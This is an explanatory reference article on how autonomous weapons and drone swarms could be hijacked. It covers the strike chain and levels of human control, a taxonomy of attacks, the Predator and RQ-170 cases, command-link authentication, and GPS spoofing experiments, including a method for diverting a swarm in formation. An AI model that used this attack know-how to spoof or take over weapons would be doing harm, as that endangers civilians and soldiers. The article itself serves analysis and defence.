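# Hijacking autonomous weapons and drone swarms: risks, assessments and safeguards

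## How autonomous weapons and drone swarms work

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that share information and adjust to one another. A single drone can be an autonomous weapon, while a swarm is not one if a person must approve every strike. Autonomous weapons and swarms both depend on software, sensors and usually radio, which makes hijacking possible. A weapon is hijacked when an unauthorised party determines, at least in part, what it does or strikes.

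The war in Ukraine has made small armed drones an everyday weapon, and computers that cost a few hundred dollars can now run image-recognition models that identify a vehicle or a fuel tank. Armed forces are reorganising in response. The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and Vincent (2026) reported the follow-up two months later in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

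### From order to impact

A strike, such as an attack on an armoured vehicle by one drone from a group, passes through a chain of people and machines, each acting on input from elsewhere. An input is "trusted" when the person or machine receiving it acts on it without an independent check. Every trusted input is a point where an attacker can interfere.

An attack begins when a commander authorises it against a certain kind of target in a certain area. The commander relies on intelligence about who is there, maps of where civilians and friendly troops are, and test results that predict how the weapon will behave. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes human control as spread along a chain of political leaders, developers, operators, commanders and advisers, who make many of their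 critical decisions well before anyone activates a weapon.

An operator enters the order at a control station, which may be a vehicle full of screens or a handheld tablet. The station converts the order into data that specify the boundary of the permitted area, the kinds of target, a time limit, and what the drone should do if it loses contact. This process relies on the person logged in being the operator and on the station's software being the version the manufacturer shipped. The operator relies on the screen, which may be their only view of the battlefield.

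The command link, a radio, satellite or cable connection, carries orders to the drone and reports back. The drone's receiver cannot observe the sender, so it accepts a message if it has the right form and, on a protected link, carries a cryptographic proof that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. Designers can also omit the link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator on the Russian drones that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Leaving out the receiver prevents attackers from getting in through the command link, but it also means that nobody can recall the drone.

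The drone needs its position to stay on course and inside its permitted area. A satellite navigation receiver calculates position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, which works only if the signals really come from those satellites. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and turning, from which the drone calculates its movement since its last known position. They need no outside signal, but their small errors accumulate. A drone can also match its camera's view against stored pictures of the ground, as the experts who examined the Zaporizhzhia wreckage believe those drones could do, but this method depends on the pictures being correct. The drone's software defines the permitted area only as a set of coordinates, so a drone with a false position can be over the wrong village while its software places it inside the boundary.

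Near the target, the drone relies on its target recogniser, a trained model that labels what the sensors detect. For each frame of video, such a model typically returns a label, a location in the picture and a score for how well the object fits the label. Its accuracy depends on a true picture and on training images that resemble the place where the drone will fight. In June 2026 that resemblance broke down without any attacker, in a trial for Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition to develop autonomous swarms. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report, reports that some of the drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups. A defence official thought they had fallen back on earlier training, in which they had learned to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert. The trucks were civilian and outside the operating area, but neither the recogniser nor the area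 limit had screened them out before human commanders rejected them as targets.

Mission software combines the results. It checks the label against the list of permitted targets and the position against the boundary, ranks the candidates, plans an approach, and aborts if a condition fails. All its information comes from the recogniser, the navigation system and the mission file loaded before take-off, and it has few ways to check any of them.

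Each drone in a swarm also takes input from the others. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that members have to share data about their own state, their flight to the target and any changes on the ground. Each drone relies on a message coming from a genuine member and on its content being true. Cryptography can verify who sent a message but not whether its content is true, since a genuine member with a faulty sensor sends false reports with valid credentials.

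Weapon release is the last step. Some drones drop a munition, while many small attack drones carry the explosive into the target themselves. The release mechanism acts on a signal from the mission software or the operator, without any information of its own about the target. A false input early in the chain can therefore reach the release mechanism even when every later part works as designed. For a similar reason, Spazian and colleagues argue that analysts should treat autonomous weapons as "systems of systems" and not look at the AI component alone. They add that testing may not be able to cover every problem that a complex system will encounter in a complex environment.

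### Who chooses the target

Drones differ most in how much of this chain runs without a person. Under remote piloting, a person watches the video and steers the drone until impact. The pilot chooses the target and can break off in the last second if the link holds. The link often fails at that point, because a drone flying low near its target has hills and buildings blocking its signal and comes within range of jammers, which drown the signal in noise.

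Drones can avoid the problem by guiding themselves onto a target that a human has chosen. InternetUA described in August 2026 how Auterion, a company that makes software and onboard computers for drones, demonstrated this on a farm in Maryland with five small quadcopters and a Cold War British tank. Using a handset, the operator enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera and marked five patches of pixels on the tank, one for each drone. After he pressed a button, the drones flew by themselves, each locked to its own patch and able to follow it if the tank moved. They flew 200 metres and hit the side of the tank one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives. They were not autonomous weapons by the definition above, because the operator had selected the target.

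In a Swedish test in January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone running Scaleout software flew over a snow-covered range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. People had set the limits beforehand. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stressed that the drone relied on a map a human had drawn. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), which retells Amir's article in Ukrainian, adds that a person pressed the start button and that a pilot stood by on an unbroken connection but did not have to step in. BAE's press release on the event did not mention the strike. The test showed that software on a small drone could detect and rank objects and strike one without human help, on a test range with the link intact. It did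 not show how the software would perform under jamming or against an enemy who hides his vehicles.

Weapons that select their own targets predate the current wave of AI. The Harpy, an Israeli drone in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. But it homes in on one kind of signal, whereas the Swedish drone had to sort objects by appearance and rank them by value.

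Company claims often blur these differences. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says drones with its technology have carried out 6,000 "autonomous" strikes in Ukraine, but that a newer version, in which AI helps identify the target, has carried out only hundreds. He says that, for now, a human commander always checks any target the AI finds before the drone may attack. A Ukrainian military representative would not comment on the figures.

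That check brings in a separate question, which is what a person must do for the strike to happen. There are three arrangements:

- **Human approval of each strike** ("in the loop"). The weapon may find and propose a target, but it waits for a yes.
- **Human supervision with a veto** ("on the loop"). The weapon goes ahead unless someone stops it in time.
- **Neither** ("out of the loop"). After launch nobody approves, and nobody can intervene.

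If the link to the operator fails, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, while a weapon subject only to a veto does. An attacker can therefore disarm the first or remove human supervision from the second just by blocking the signal. Labels such as "on the loop" don't reliably show which arrangement is in force. The Pentagon official who described the Swarm Forge trials to Bloomberg placed the human commanders "on the loop", but said they confirm the choice of target, which most writers would call approval.

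Human approval is sometimes a rule about how a machine is used rather than a requirement built into it. Meier says that his company's technology, for example, can already run the whole process without a person. Spazian and colleagues write that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that people choose to grant machines more of it.

Official definitions of autonomous weapons still vary. The main US policy, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including those on armed platforms that people operate remotely. Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as an example of a semi-autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the UN talks on the subject have their own working definition.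 Spazian and colleagues sort definitions into three groups, based on the technology, the role of the human, or the tasks that the machine performs alone. The definition in this reference belongs to the third group and is based on the tasks of selecting and engaging targets.

### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Experts who spoke to The Cipher Brief say a swarm needs at least three drones that coordinate their behaviour in changing conditions. Ukraine used more than 100 drones to attack Russian air bases in June 2025, in the operation known as Spider Web, but they were not a swarm because they relied heavily on human direction. The Zaporizhzhia drones also fell short. About six flew together, apparently without pilots, but none transmitted a radio signal, so there was no evident way for one to adjust to what another had found. In a 2022 Chinese test, a group of drones flew through a bamboo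 forest, which met only part of the standard because the obstacles did not move and the drones were not under fire.

Designers can place the coordination in different parts of the system. Under central control, one station collects every drone's reports, computes a plan and sends each drone its task. Operators can easily understand what the swarm is doing because the whole plan is in one place. But the station needs a working link to every drone, and anyone who can send commands as the station can control the whole swarm.

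In a swarm with a lead drone, that drone communicates with the operator and does much of the planning, and the others get their course from it. This reduces long-distance radio traffic, but the swarm needs a rule for replacing a leader that crashes or stops transmitting. The other drones must rely on that rule and accept directions from whichever drone it selects.

In a swarm with no central controller, each drone applies the same rules to what it senses and what its neighbours report, much as birds in a flock keep their spacing. Hungarian researchers have reported a 100-drone swarm of this kind. Shooting down any one drone does little to such a swarm, but a supervisor has a harder time predicting its behaviour or calling it off because the plan isn't held in any one place. A false report can also pass from neighbour to neighbour. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions among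 autonomous systems, such as those within a swarm, can create feedback loops that nobody designed.

Real systems mix these. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reported that one operator sent three armed drones against three separate targets at once in Florida on 13 January 2026. According to Defense and Munitions, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strike, while software handled navigation, formation and final guidance and kept the drones out of one another's way.

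### Tests and combat use in 2026

Reported figures for how many drones one person can direct range from three to a hundred, and the largest come from the least demanding settings. The figure of a hundred comes from Saab, the Swedish arms manufacturer. heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab* noted that those drones would at first carry reconnaissance equipment. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, counted ten drones in the demonstration video. Karpenko (2026), in *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием*, a Russian state broadcaster's summary of a report in The Times, gives a figure of 18 per person in tests by at least six European companies. It also mentions American demonstrations of networks of more than 100 craft but doesn't give the number of operators.

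| Group | Drones | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auterion, Florida, January 2026 | 3 | Live-fire test, one operator | Inside Unmanned Systems |
| Auterion, Maryland, reported August 2026 | 5 | Demonstration with chalk, one operator | InternetUA |
| Six European companies, reported August 2026 | 18 | Tests, one operator | Karpenko |
| Saab, January 2025 | 10 shown, up to 100 claimed | Reconnaissance demonstration | Gosselin-Malo; heise online |
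| Ukrainian units with Swarmer software, reported 2025 | 3 to 8 | Combat, more than 100 uses | The Cipher Brief |

Only the last row describes combat. Swarmer is a Ukrainian company, and The Cipher Brief takes the figures from The Wall Street Journal. Auterion's drones in Ukraine attack individually. On this evidence, swarms are being used in battle, but they are small. Other armies are still running trials. FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones* reports that the Norwegian Army took delivery of drones for operational testing, and the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes an experiment with Australian and American troops. The Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department had not yet found a single company that could do everything it needs, and that giving combat drones enough computing power to run AI remained hard. A person at another company chosen for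 the next round of Swarm Forge said that radio links could be difficult to set up properly. Companies also have to adapt target recognition to different surroundings.

The most detailed case of a machine selecting targets in combat is the strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians at a petrol station. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and that the drone then picked its final target, such as propane tanks, by itself. The drone had no antenna, so a pilot could not have steered it by radio, but a drone flying blindly to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The stronger evidence comes from the onboard computer. Its memory was not encrypted, and investigators say the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry,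 2026) notes that the computer, an Nvidia model, is not sold in Russia but is available through resale.

All of this comes from one side in the war. The Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the Nvidia chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, a more cautious claim than saying that this drone chose this target. The drone did not reach the tanks. It crashed into a wall and the debris killed the victims, according to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, a Norwegian wire report.

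Still, an unpiloted drone with onboard recognition software fits what the Russian and Ukrainian armies are known to be trying. Meduza reports that until this year they had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto targets that an operator had already chosen. Ukraine says that Russia has tested autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. As of late August, nobody had reported deaths from attacks by these systems.

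## What counts as hijacking a weapon

The definition of hijacking given earlier, which requires only some influence by an unauthorised party, is broader than the one in aviation law. The *2010 Beijing Protocol* (2010), which amends the 1970 treaty against aircraft hijacking, makes it an offence to seize or exercise control of an aircraft in service by force, by threats or "by any technological means". Under this wording, a hijacker need not be on board, but the offence still requires control. An attacker can redirect a weapon without controlling it. For example, someone who transmits false satellite signals can send a drone off course by making it miscalculate its position, while it still follows its original orders.

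"Unauthorised" refers to the act, so a soldier with a valid login who sends a drone against a target that nobody in the chain of command approved has hijacked it, and counts as an outsider for that strike.

### Five kinds of hijacking

Researchers have sorted attacks on drones in several ways. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey of the field, divides them by what they disrupt: coordination between drones, coordination with the command centre, or the drone's own functions. For weapons it is more useful to ask how the attacker gains influence, because each route leaves different traces and needs a different defence. There are five:

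- **Deception.** The attacker leaves the weapon's software and orders alone and presents its sensors with something false. This can be a counterfeit navigation signal (spoofing) or an altered scene that the target recogniser mislabels.
- **Takeover.** The weapon obeys the attacker's orders as if they came from its operator. The attacker has to get past whatever protects the command link or the control station.
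- **Corruption.** The attacker tampers with the weapon's software, model or data so that it misbehaves while seeming to work. This can happen long before launch, for instance at a supplier.
- **Capture.** Someone other than the owner gets physical possession of the weapon. Possession alone redirects nothing, but the new holder can try to launch the weapon, reprogram it or study it.
- **Misuse of authorised access.** An operator, technician or commander uses genuine credentials to give an order they have no authority to give. The weapon and its cryptography work correctly throughout.

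An attacker can combine these methods, for example by studying a captured drone to learn how to deceive the next one. Some methods are harder to classify. Vignard, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quotes the analyst Paul Scharre on "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting a weapon's predictable behaviour to trick it into acting as the attacker wants. The attacker may not need a false signal. If a weapon always attacks the hottest object in view, an enemy can light a fire to divert it. This still counts as deception, because the attacker has staged the scene.

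### Jamming and eavesdropping

Computer security specialists distinguish attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report by Puscas for the same UN institute, applies this distinction to AI. Eavesdropping is an attack on confidentiality, because an outsider learns something. Jamming is an attack on availability, because the weapon or its operator loses a signal. Hijacking is an attack on integrity. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, describes integrity attacks on trained models as causing incorrect output. Eavesdropping or jamming may help a hijacker, but neither gives the weapon a new target.

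Jamming comes closest to hijacking when the attacker knows how the weapon responds to losing its signal. Depending on its settings, a drone may return home, land where it is or carry on. Jamming a drone to make it land in a particular place counts as hijacking, because the attacker is exploiting its predictable behaviour. The radio noise may be identical when an attacker only wants to stop the drone, which is just jamming, so the classification depends on the attacker's intent and knowledge.

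### Two tests, applied to hard cases

An incident is hijacking only if an outsider changed what the weapon did and chose its new target. If no outsider changed what it did, the incident may be eavesdropping, a malfunction or an operator's mistake. An outsider who only disrupts the original strike hasn't hijacked the weapon, even if someone dies where it comes down.

An attack can partly meet the second test, because the attacker may choose a direction or an area without choosing a building. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania accuses Russia of using false satellite signals to steer Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace. If Russia did choose the direction, it partly hijacked the drones.

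Militants in Iraq used $26 off-the-shelf software to intercept live video from American Predator drones, according to a December 2009 Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009). The Predators sent their video unencrypted, so the militants only had to receive it. US forces later found recordings on captured laptops. According to Mark's *Militants Hack Unencrypted Drone Feeds* (2009), the Pentagon confirmed the interception, but officials said there was no proof that the militants had altered any flight or disrupted a mission.

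The case fails the first test. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* does not call it a breach, because there was no protection to break. The video could still have warned people to leave before a strike, but the weapon itself would have worked as before. In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), a security researcher gave three likely reasons for the lack of encryption: the difficulty of encrypting video when engineers designed the Predator, the work of managing secret keys, and cost. An unnamed defence official said the military had dealt with the problem, according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009).

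In April 2026 a drone hit a four-storey apartment building in the Russian city of Syzran, where drones had previously attacked an oil refinery. Part of the building collapsed, and rescuers pulled four people, including a child, from the rubble. Russian sources said that electronic warfare might have "suppressed" the drone before it crashed, according to *In Syzran, due to the operation of Russian electronic warfare*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. If they are right, the defenders changed what the drone did but didn't choose where it crashed, so the case meets only the first test for hijacking and counts as jamming. The cause remains unconfirmed, and Ukraine had not commented when UNN published its report.

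**A drone tricked into striking a decoy.** In the Swedish test described earlier, a convincing dummy that ranked above the armoured vehicle as a target would have drawn the explosive charge instead. Whoever built the dummy would have changed what the drone did and, by placing it, chosen what the drone hit. This passes both tests, so it counts as deception. A human pilot has a chance to notice that a tank is made of plywood, while an autonomous weapon has only its software. That difference supports calling this hijacking, though the word may sound excessive because armies have always used decoys and pilots can fall for them too. The harm depends on what the deceiver chooses. A dummy in an empty field wastes a munition belonging to the drone's operator, but similar deception could make a weapon misread a civilian vehicle as a military one.

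### Iran and the RQ-170

In late November 2011, American operators lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone on a CIA mission. Iran soon announced that it had the aircraft. The RQ-170 was unarmed, so it was not strictly a weapon, but a method that could bring it down in a chosen place might also work on an armed drone.

The first statements left most of what happened unclear. Some early Iranian reports suggested that Iran had shot the drone down, while a military official said it had minor damage and was in Iranian hands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran says its military has U.S. drone in its possession* (2011). ISAF (2011), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, said only that the operators of a missing reconnaissance drone had "lost control of the aircraft".

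Iran's detailed account came from an unnamed engineer who said he was working on the captured drone. In *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, he told The Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot. They then falsified its satellite position so that it landed in Iran while calculating that it was at its base in Afghanistan, and they did not have to break into the command link. He said the landing site's altitude differed from the real base's by a few metres, which damaged the drone's underside and explained why Iran had covered that part with banners on television. By his account, Iran combined jamming, deception and capture, and the incident meets both tests.

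American officials said from the start that Iran had not caused the loss of the drone, but they never settled publicly on what had. Within days, the Pentagon ruled out "hostile activity of any kind", Good Morning America reported. Investigators' leading theory was that the drone had gone into a default automatic landing, but they did not know why, according to Fox News' *Administration sets low expectations for chance of drone being returned*. A ten-week CIA review then pointed to one of the drone's three main data streams, which had begun sending bad information to the operator, who may have landed the drone by mistake. A congressional official called it "a U.S. technical problem", but the investigators could not reproduce the malfunction and had no aircraft to examine, Fox News' *US data in Iranian hands after downed drone* reported. General Norton Schwartz, then head of the US Air Force,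 said the Air Force knew the cause and Iran had nothing to do with it, but he would not say what the cause was, according to Ragan, writing for SecurityWeek.

Most of the outside experts interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* thought the drone was more likely to have malfunctioned and glided to a rough landing than to have been attacked. To do what the engineer described, Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft, jam its encrypted navigation signal and substitute a false one that the drone would accept. Dennis Gormley, a specialist in uncrewed aircraft, thought it implausible that Iran's air defences could even find the aircraft. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought it might have been possible with Russian or Chinese help. But Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the newspaper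 that sending a drone off course by manipulating its satellite navigation was "certainly possible", though not easy.

The RQ-170's condition does not show whether Iran hijacked it. Analysts had expected a shot-down or crashed RQ-170 to be a pile of wreckage, so a nearly intact one suggests some kind of controlled descent. But an automatic landing after a fault would leave the aircraft just as intact as a landing that Iran had arranged. Dan Goure of the Lexington Institute, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How valuable is downed US drone to Iran?*, named two possibilities, an electronic attack or a glitch in the command-and-control system.

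Iran certainly captured the drone. AFP's *Obama demands Iran return downed US drone* (2011) reported that President Obama confirmed Iran had it and asked for it back. Iran's claim to have caused the loss is unproven. The claim comes from an anonymous engineer and from Iranian officials who had reason to boast. American officials denied it, but admitting it would have embarrassed them.

### Telling attack from malfunction

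Attack, malfunction and human error can look alike because a weapon responds to an input, whatever produced it. A drone may fly the same wrong path, while its software otherwise works normally, because an attacker fed it a false position, its receiver broke or its operator entered the wrong coordinates. The drone's log is often unavailable because the crash destroyed the computer or the enemy has it. A log that survives may show the position the drone calculated but not why that position was wrong.

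Autonomy makes hijacking harder to detect. Vignard points out that operators who have no contact with a weapon may not know that someone has compromised it. Operators who do have contact may still miss the signs, because systems built on machine learning sometimes behave unexpectedly when nothing is wrong. Operators who are used to this are less likely to recognise unexpected behaviour as a sign of an attack.

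The US Department of Defense uses the single term "failure" for any loss of intended function, whether the cause is human error, a coding mistake, a cyberattack, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, spoofing or a decoy. This broad term makes sense for engineers, who have to prevent unintended strikes whatever the cause, but it is less useful to a government deciding whether another state has attacked it.

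With enough evidence, investigators can sometimes find a definite cause. A US accident board traced the crash of one military drone to its fuel control unit and ruled out a command link fault and hostile fire, according to Air Force Special Operations Command. The RQ-170 investigators did not have the aircraft and could not reproduce a malfunction.

If an autonomous weapon struck civilians or its own side, nobody would know whom to blame until investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, an error or an attack. Vignard expects that the owner might ground the whole class of weapons in the meantime. An attacker could therefore take many weapons out of service by subverting one, and a malfunction that looked like an attack could do the same.

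Other governments also have to judge the incident, often before any investigation is complete. Puscas warns that malfunctions can lead to miscalculation and escalation between states. A government that mistakes a fault for an attack may retaliate against a country that did nothing, while one that makes the opposite mistake leaves the weakness unfixed. A state whose drone has killed civilians can also falsely blame hijackers, and a state that has learned to hijack drones may prefer to keep quiet about it. Harry Raduege, a retired US Air Force general, doubted Iran's story partly for that last reason.

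Hijacking an armed drone would have the most serious consequences. After the RQ-170 affair, David Aitel, who ran an offensive cyber software company, told The Christian Science Monitor that a hijacked drone firing on friendly troops or an embassy would be a "nightmare scenario". So far, governments have reacted to stray drones with some restraint. When a Russian drone hit an apartment block in Romania in May 2026 and wounded two people, NATO condemned the attack without threatening retaliation, Livingstone reports, though Romania's foreign minister said the strike could justify emergency consultations under the alliance's treaty. That restraint leaves time to investigate, but governments might respond to a strike that killed dozens of people before investigating it.

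### Three grades of evidence

Because causes are so hard to establish, claims about hijacking need sorting by the evidence behind them:

1. **Seen in war.** Someone did it to a military system in a real conflict or operation, and there is good evidence of the cause as well as the result.
2. **Shown in experiment.** Researchers or armed forces produced the effect in a test, on real equipment or in simulation.
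3. **Argued from design.** The way a system works implies that the attack is possible, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it on a comparable system.

Grades apply to individual claims, so one incident can involve claims with different grades. The interception of Predator video and Iran's capture of the RQ-170 were both seen in war. Iran's claim that it deceived the RQ-170 is only argued from design, with disputed testimony in its favour. Vignard's scenario, in which an adversary turns an autonomous weapon against the force that deployed it, is also only argued from design.

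A higher grade means an attack is better established, not that it is more dangerous. Evidence from war favours attacks that leave visible results or that someone wants to publicise, so well-hidden software corruption might never appear in it. Experimenters often know the system they attack far better than an enemy would, which can make an attack look easier than it is. Arguments from design are the weakest grade, but they can give early warning. For example, US officials had known since the Bosnia campaign of the 1990s that outsiders could receive the Predator's unencrypted video, but according to The Christian Science Monitor, the Pentagon assumed local adversaries would not know how.

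## False commands and false positions

A drone usually receives orders from its operator and timing signals from navigation satellites by radio, and an outsider can imitate both. Forged orders are easier to prevent than forged satellite signals, because an operator and a drone can share a secret before the flight, whereas navigation satellites broadcast to everyone.

### How a drone checks its orders

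Encryption scrambles an order so that only someone with the right key can read it. But encryption alone doesn't prove who sent the order. With some ciphers, an attacker who cannot read an order can still alter the scrambled version, and the drone will decode it into a different order.

Authentication closes that gap. The control station computes a number, called a tag, from the order and a secret key, and sends the tag with the order. The drone holds the same key, repeats the calculation and ignores the order if its result differs. Any change to the order changes the tag unpredictably, so an attacker without the key can only guess the tag. If the tag is 64 binary digits long, a guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts.

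An attacker might instead record a genuine order and send it again later. The tag would still be correct, so an order to land that was first sent over friendly ground could make the drone land where the enemy can capture it. Designers prevent this by putting a running number in each message before the station computes the tag. The drone then rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted.

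These checks don't help against jamming, which stops orders from reaching the drone. They also don't help if the attacker has stolen the key or is using the operator's station.

Cheap civilian drones have often lacked some of these protections, mostly for commercial reasons. Buyers wanted a controller that paired with the drone in seconds, worked with other suppliers' parts and cost little. Authentication adds data to every message, and somebody has to create the keys, load them and replace them after a loss. Armed forces have staff for that work and have always expected enemies to interfere with their radios. In 2013, *Hacking Drones*, by Wesson and Humphreys, still called for technical steps to secure the signals that guide civilian drones, partly because someone might take over an aircraft to use it as a weapon. Some newer commercial drones do encrypt their links, and the Predator, an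 expensive military aircraft, had an open video channel. But the difference between civilian and military links matters for weapons because many of the small attack drones in Ukraine grew out of hobby designs and use commercial radio parts.

Some companies sell takeover systems as a defence against drones. They say the system recognises a drone from its radio traffic, sends commands that the drone accepts as its operator's, and lands it at a chosen spot. This appeals to airports and event organisers because jamming a drone or shooting it down may make it fall on people. But the method can only work on radio links that the company has studied and whose protection is missing or faulty. A successful demonstration on a popular commercial drone is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a military drone with well-protected keys.

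### How a false position steers a drone

A satellite navigation receiver needs signals from at least four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny changes in apparent arrival time move the calculated position a long way. The format of civilian signals is public, and Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) point out in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* that civilian GPS has neither encryption nor authentication. A receiver will generally lock on to a fake signal that is stronger than the real one.

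Suppose a drone has orders to hover above a crossroads, and false signals persuade it that it has drifted 200 metres east. Its autopilot steers west to correct the error and stops when the calculated position is back above the crossroads. The drone is now 200 metres west of where it should be, and its software registers nothing wrong. A drone flying to a fixed target would likewise strike 200 metres west of it. The rule is simple:

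*true position = intended position − false shift*

An attacker who feeds a drone false positions controls only the shift between its true and reported positions, while the drone's own orders set its intended position. The attacker can make the drone miss without knowing its destination, but to choose what it hits instead, the attacker must know the destination or at least watch the drone's flight and continuously adjust the shift.

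Military satellite signals are harder to fake because an outsider cannot generate a matching signal without their secret code. This is one reason Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, called Iran's account of capturing the RQ-170 "highly questionable". They added that some experts thought the method might have worked if jamming the military signals made the aircraft switch to civilian ones.

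### Experiments on real drones

On 19 June 2012, Shepard and colleagues at the University of Texas tested how hard it would be to mislead a drone that relied on civilian GPS. They ran the test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. Their target was the university's own unmodified helicopter drone, which was about five feet long and representative of those police forces used. The drone hovered about 60 feet up, and the transmitter stood on a hilltop some 620 metres away.

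The false signals at first matched the real ones closely, so the receiver switched to them without a jump in position. The researchers then introduced a false movement, and the drone moved the opposite way to compensate. In the last three demonstrations they forced it downwards, even though it took its height from an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported. This worked because its software still used the GPS reading of vertical speed to predict its height. The altimeter did not protect the drone, because the software combined the two readings instead of checking one against the other.

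*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) presents the theory alongside the field results. It counts a drone as captured once the attacker can eventually dictate the drone's estimates of its own position and velocity. The attack met that standard, but the paper describes the control that followed as "rudimentary", with unrecoverable navigation errors that made the drone crash. A safety pilot stood by during the White Sands tests to prevent that. Shepard and colleagues explain that steering is much harder than capture because, once the false signals stop the autopilot from tracking the drone's real position, the attacker has to do the autopilot's job. This requires knowing the drone's true location to within metres at every moment and predicting how it will react. They judged that crashing a drone this way was not difficult "but fine-grained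 control certainly is".

In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker could fully control a drone's movements with GPS signals alone. They used popular commercial models from DJI and Autel, which have cameras and other navigation aids, and changed the false signals in real time as a person steered. Despite these aids, the drones were vulnerable, but complete control required careful manipulation throughout. The researchers worked in a closed chamber, so they did not have to find or track the drones. An enemy would have to do both from a distance, with the aircraft moving at speed.

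More recent work reduces the need for tracking. In *GNSS-WASP*, Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025) used several synchronised transmitters to shift the calculated position of every receiver in an area, without knowing where any of them was. A single ordinary transmitter makes all the receivers in range calculate the same false position, which a group of drones could detect by comparing their positions. With the newer method, the calculated positions stay roughly the true distances apart, so a swarm could move off course in formation. In tests with two real receivers about 10 metres apart, the error in the calculated distance between them averaged 0.97 metres at a point a kilometre from the centre of the area. In simulation, the attack diverted four receivers in a square without being detected.

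That result weakens two common defences, comparing receivers with each other and comparing satellite positions with inertial sensors. But the researchers tested a prototype on receivers, not on armed drones in flight. They also found that a dedicated set of receivers could detect the attack by collecting error statistics over time. Yao and colleagues simulated how one misled drone can disturb its neighbours in a swarm.

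Digitally signed satellite signals would give only partial protection against spoofing. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues recommended adding digital signatures to civilian GPS and requiring larger civilian drones to pass four standard spoofing tests. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages. A signature proves that the message is genuine, but the receiver calculates its position from when the message arrives. Tibaldo and colleagues cite work in which researchers defeated Galileo's scheme by selectively delaying genuine signals.

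### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states

In 2026 Ukraine was sending long-range drones against oil ports and refineries in north-western Russia, and dozens of news reports described some of them coming down in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. These incidents looked like the experiments above, but on the scale of a war.

The first drone crashed near Lake Lavysas in Lithuania on 23 March. The Polish research centre OSW, in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), judged that Russian electronic warfare had probably pushed it off course during an attack on the oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later one drone crashed in the Latvian village of Dobročina and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, without interrupting the electricity supply. OSW thought both may have been heading for the port of Ust-Luga. At the end of the month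 two drones fell in Finland, one with an unexploded warhead, and Estonia found drone debris in Tartu County. An Estonian official quoted in European Pravda's *Pieces of unidentified drone found in Estonia* (2026) said Russia diverted attacking drones "using various means" and that these had most likely gone off course.

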